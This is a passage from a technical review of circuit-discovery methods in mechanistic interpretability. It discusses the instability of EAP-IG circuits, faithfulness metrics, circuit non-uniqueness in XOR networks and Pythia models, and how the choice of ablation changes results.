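Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG change with the prompts, using three language models and three tasks. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Circuits from newly generated or paraphrased prompts were more alike, with means of 0.790 and 0.799.

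EAP-IG's approximation causes only part of the variation. On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's effect exactly by patching it, and the effect still varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings could matter even more than changing the prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year-completion task, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086, and on IOI the index between EAP-IG and a related method was 0.071. The circuits' sizes imply that the first pair shared three of 35 edges and the second pair one of 14. The IOI figure is weaker evidence because all the IOI circuits in that comparison were tiny and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so there is little reason to expect them to share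 edges.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. That is a reasonable minimum, but the index doesn't measure accuracy, since a method that marked the same wrong edges every time would score 1.

A researcher can separate the effect of the matching threshold from variation between prompt samples by running each method on many resampled sets of prompts and scoring every resulting circuit at every threshold. Suppose three runs have recalls of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under a loose rule and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 under a strict one. Switching to the strict rule lowers recall by 0.3 in every run, while the runs differ by up to 0.2 under either rule. If one method beats another in every run under the loose rule and loses in every run under the strict one, their ranking depends on the matching rule. If it wins about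 half the runs at every threshold, the methods are too unstable to rank, which a smooth curve from a single run would not show.

Comparing edge rankings also helps. Seth and colleagues report the rank correlation between two runs' scores alongside the Jaccard index. A high correlation with a low Jaccard index suggests that the method ranks edges consistently and that many of them lie close to the score threshold.

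Better scoring can reduce some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant called CEAP. EAP-IG gives every gradient along the path from corrupted to clean input equal weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the edge's activation moves at that step. If the path has K steps, zₖ is the activation at step k and gₖ is the gradient there, the CEAP score is

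Σ (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ) · gₖ

with k running from 0 to K − 1. Suppose that K = 2 and the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first step, where the gradient is 0, then stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 4. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2 and CEAP gives it 0, which is more sensible because the activation never moved while the output was sensitive to it. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits agreed with each other at least about as well as EAP-IG's, and often better.

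CEAP does not remove variation caused by wording. When Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, the prompts' templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found high agreement for paraphrased prompts, but this may be because they averaged scores over whole data sets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. If a model uses different circuits for different templates, a reference found with one template is wrong for another, so a sweep should score each template separately before combining the scores.

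## When a circuit misses the reference but still works

Scoring each template separately doesn't help if several circuits work equally well on the same prompts. A method could then return a working circuit that shares few edges with the reference, and a strict matching rule would count most of its edges as mistakes. If this happens often, low recall may reflect which circuit the researcher wrote down more than any fault in the method. The alternative is to ignore the reference and test whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

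### Measuring whether a circuit works

For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that its logit difference equals the full model's. Scores above 1 are possible. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers, for example, may favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

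Since faithfulness changes with circuit size, Mueller and colleagues also integrate it over k, the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. The benchmark estimates both from its ten circuit sizes. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size up to half the edges and 1 at larger sizes, while another's have 0.8 and then 1. Both methods have a CMD of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but their CPRs are 1.1 and 0.9. The first method's higher CPR may only mean that it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

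Both integrals give small circuits very little weight. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every tested size up to 2% of the edges (about 650 edges in GPT-2 small) and 1 from 5% upwards, its CMD would be only 0.034. A method could therefore fail at all the sizes where circuits are easiest to interpret and still score about as well as EAP did on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits).

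### High overlap with low faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness. EAP's circuits shared many nodes with circuits found by hand, but on IOI, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores passed 0.8.

A single edge can account for much of a circuit's performance but have little effect on its recall. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges, while the other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Missing one edge of a 500-edge reference would lower recall by only 0.002.

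Hanna and colleagues also tested circuits on tasks other than their own. Two of the tasks were naming a country from its capital and naming the category of a word such as "diamonds". The circuits for these tasks had a node overlap of 0.58 (intersection over union). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted both results.

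### Six methods on the IOI task

Seth and colleagues report overlap and faithfulness side by side for GPT-2 small. They measure faithfulness twice, once replacing the activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones and once with zeros. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that uses a path adapted to the model between the two inputs instead of a straight line.

| Method | Canonical heads found, of 15 | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros |
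|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

With zeros, EAP-GP has the second-lowest faithfulness despite finding the most canonical heads, and contextual decomposition has the highest despite finding none. ACDC scores poorly on both faithfulness measures and finds two canonical heads, which is close to the number expected by chance. Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to converting a variable-size set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

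They conclude that contextual decomposition found an equally faithful circuit that differs from the canonical one. But the overlap and faithfulness columns describe circuits of different sizes. The overlap column uses each method's 15 highest-scoring nodes out of 156 (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks). The faithfulness columns use a sparsity setting of 0.3, which kept 371 of 528 nodes (70%) when Seth and colleagues used it on Llama-3.2-1B. The same share of GPT-2 small's nodes would be 109.

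If contextual decomposition's circuit had 109 nodes, it included 94 of the 141 nodes outside its top 15. All the canonical heads are among those 141, so choosing 94 at random would include ten canonical heads on average. The circuit with a faithfulness of 1.000 may therefore contain most of them, so the result is poor evidence that a circuit can work without them. A fairer comparison would measure the faithfulness of the top 15 nodes alone, or the whole circuit's overlap with the canonical heads.

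Circuits this large also make faithfulness easier to achieve. EAP-IG's circuit scored 2.1 times as high as random circuits of the same size, so even the random circuits reached nearly half its score. These results come from a single random seed, with 256 prompts for discovery and 256 for evaluation, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

### Many circuits for one logic gate

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* supports the objection more firmly, with an exhaustive search of a small network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The search found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

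The median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, so it might have fewer explanations for each than its size suggests.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, most of which had only three neurons. They couldn't search the earlier layers, which were much wider.

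These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms. The search did not require a circuit to be minimal, so a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra edge could count as two. The search also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and another kind of ablation might have given a different count.

### Many circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the objection in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its main task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again. It must then repeat the target. The researchers built the sequences from words in one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of all four. They drew three sets of sequences for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

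The circuits looked different across bands. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.366, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 54% of their edges. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger than circuits for common ones. Someone who saw only the edge lists might conclude that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

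But circuits from the same band differed nearly as much, with a mean index of 0.385 in the largest model. Only 21% to 27% of that model's edges appeared in all three draws from a band. Still, across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on another draw's test prompts was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own.

To test whether the differences between bands mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added the edges that ACDC had found for only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy:

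transfer efficiency = mean gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition

A value of 1 means the added edges help equally in every condition. The models' values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The added edges mattered, but they were barely specific to one kind of word.

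In another experiment, which didn't depend on ACDC, the researchers overwrote the model's internal state on a prompt from one band with its state on a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time.

Whole circuits were less interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. If so, some of the smaller circuits left out edges that the model needs for harder inputs, and low recall would be a fair criticism of them.

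A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 also remained on the same condition. The paper argues that this came from the use of corrupted activations, because it disappeared with zeros and was not statistically significant with mean activations. This argument is weak for the three largest models. Their circuits hardly worked with zeros, so there was little advantage to measure, and the estimated advantage with mean activations was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07. A small difference between the bands therefore remains possible.

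As a positive control, the researchers also checked whether their tests could detect two mechanisms that really were different. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized pairing. Seven models learned to do both. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and ablating MLPs did the reverse.

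For those six models, the mean Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a clean separation between attention heads and MLPs, but they might still miss a subtler one, such as two mechanisms that use the same edges at different token positions.

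A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99 across the bands with matched word lengths, and only one of the five models had a significant advantage on the same band.

ACDC may be selecting different edges from one copying mechanism with redundant connections, so these results don't show that each model contains many separate copying mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats fully independent pathways as possible but unproven.

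### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

A circuit can also appear to work because the test restores edges that the method didn't select. Source-level evaluation can do this because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

In the earlier six-edge example, the method marked A→B and C→output. Edge-level evaluation keeps only those two, so information from A never reaches the output. Source-level evaluation also restores A→C and A→output, which gives A two routes to the output that the method missed.

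In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the universal core, which is deliberately incomplete, by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. The full circuits in the largest model already had an average edge-level accuracy of 0.88, so source-level evaluation could raise that average by at most 0.12. Source-level evaluation is reasonable if a claim only names components, but a claim about particular edges needs an edge-level test.

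### How the ablation changes the answer

Faithfulness, like overlap, depends on the researcher's choices. In the table from Seth and colleagues, EAP-GP's faithfulness fell from 1.000 to 0.217 when zeros replaced corrupted activations. Their circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse when they used corrupted activations, but scored −2.61 when they used zeros. That score means the circuit favoured compliance with harmful requests more strongly than the full model did with harmless ones.

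The problem was known before these experiments. Seth and colleagues cite *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) for the finding that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

Different ablations remove different information. A corrupted IOI prompt still needs a name at the end, so its activations preserve that information, and the edges that carry it seem unnecessary. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information, and the same edges become essential. Neither circuit is wrong, but a method that uses one ablation will appear to make mistakes if the reference came from the other. The same mismatch could also make a method look inaccurate on a compiled model whose program is known exactly.

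Faithfulness scores also tend to favour methods that use the same ablation as the test. Mueller and colleagues tested all circuits with corrupted activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored better when it also used corrupted activations (a CMD of 0.03) than when it used mean activations (0.29). Yet the version with mean activations recovered the known circuit in their specially trained model slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. The CMD and AUROC figures come from different models, so they don't show that the same edges were both more accurate and less faithful.

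### Working without being the mechanism

Even under a well-chosen ablation, a faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose heads X and Y do the same job and either is enough. A circuit containing X, Y or both then has a faithfulness of 1. The intact model uses both heads, so a reference that lists both is correct, and 0.5 is the right recall for a circuit with only X.

Ablating X in both the full model and the circuit reveals that the circuit is missing Y, because the circuit fails while the model still works using Y. Wang and colleagues applied a completeness test based on this idea to the IOI circuit. Hanna and colleagues expect that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique, even though many circuits may be equally faithful. They also warn that testing completeness takes a lot of compute and that there is no obvious way to choose which components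 to ablate.

If they are right, some of the apparent non-uniqueness comes from methods that discard redundant parts. ACDC's edge-by-edge pruning is likely to do this.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with one reference | the method found the listed parts | that the unlisted parts it found are wrong |
| Faithfulness | the circuit is enough under one ablation | that it includes every part the model uses |
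| Removing the circuit from the model | the behaviour needs something in the circuit | that it needs every edge |
| Ablating the same parts in the circuit and the model | the circuit lacks a backup or other part | that nothing is missing, unless the test covers every combination |
| Transfer to other inputs | the circuit works on those inputs too | that two circuits carry out the same steps |

The 75 copying circuits show a limit of removal tests. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 0.44% or less, even though circuits for the same model often differed in many edges. Each circuit contained something essential, but many of its edges were probably replaceable.

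*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But a faithful circuit isn't necessarily useful for control. Seth and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using ten methods of scoring components. The methods that gave more faithful circuits under corrupted activations tended to preserve less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model and one data set, but it is a good reason to test the intended use directly.

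### Scoring against several correct circuits

If several circuits really are equivalent, the reference can be a set of circuits, R₁ to Rₙ. The researcher compares the marked edges M with each one and keeps the best match:

score(M) = maxⱼ |M ∩ Rⱼ| / |M ∪ Rⱼ|

Precision and recall should then both come from that circuit. Otherwise, a method's precision could come from one reference and its recall from another.

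In the six-edge graph, suppose that A→B→output and A→C→output are each enough for the behaviour. A method that marks either complete route scores 1. The earlier method marked A→B and C→output, one edge from each route. Its best score against either route is 1/3, with a precision and recall of 0.5. This low score is appropriate because the two edges don't form a route.

Combining both routes into a single list of four edges would hide this failure. The two disconnected edges would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, the same as a complete route. Weighting each edge by the number of references that contain it wouldn't help, since every edge here belongs to exactly one.

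The combined list is still the right reference for a claim about everything the intact model uses. If the model uses both routes, a method that finds only one has missed half the mechanism. The best-match score suits the weaker claim that the method found a circuit sufficient for the behaviour.

More references also make chance matches more likely. A random choice of connections in the XOR network would exactly match one particular circuit once in 262,144 tries, but would match at least one of the 85 reference circuits about once in 3,084. A permutation test must therefore choose the best reference again for every random set of marks.

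The researcher should also fix the set of reference circuits before testing any methods. If they later added each faithful circuit that a method found, every faithful circuit would get a perfect score, and the comparison would measure only faithfulness.

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but repeated runs on different prompts could supply candidates for the set. Each candidate would need to pass edge-level tests on new prompts. Keeping only the edges common to every run is too strict. In the largest Pythia model, this universal core retained 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. A list of these majority edges is a reasonable reference when one mechanism has unstable edges, but it could be useless when there are two independent routes, because edges from both might fall short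 of a majority.
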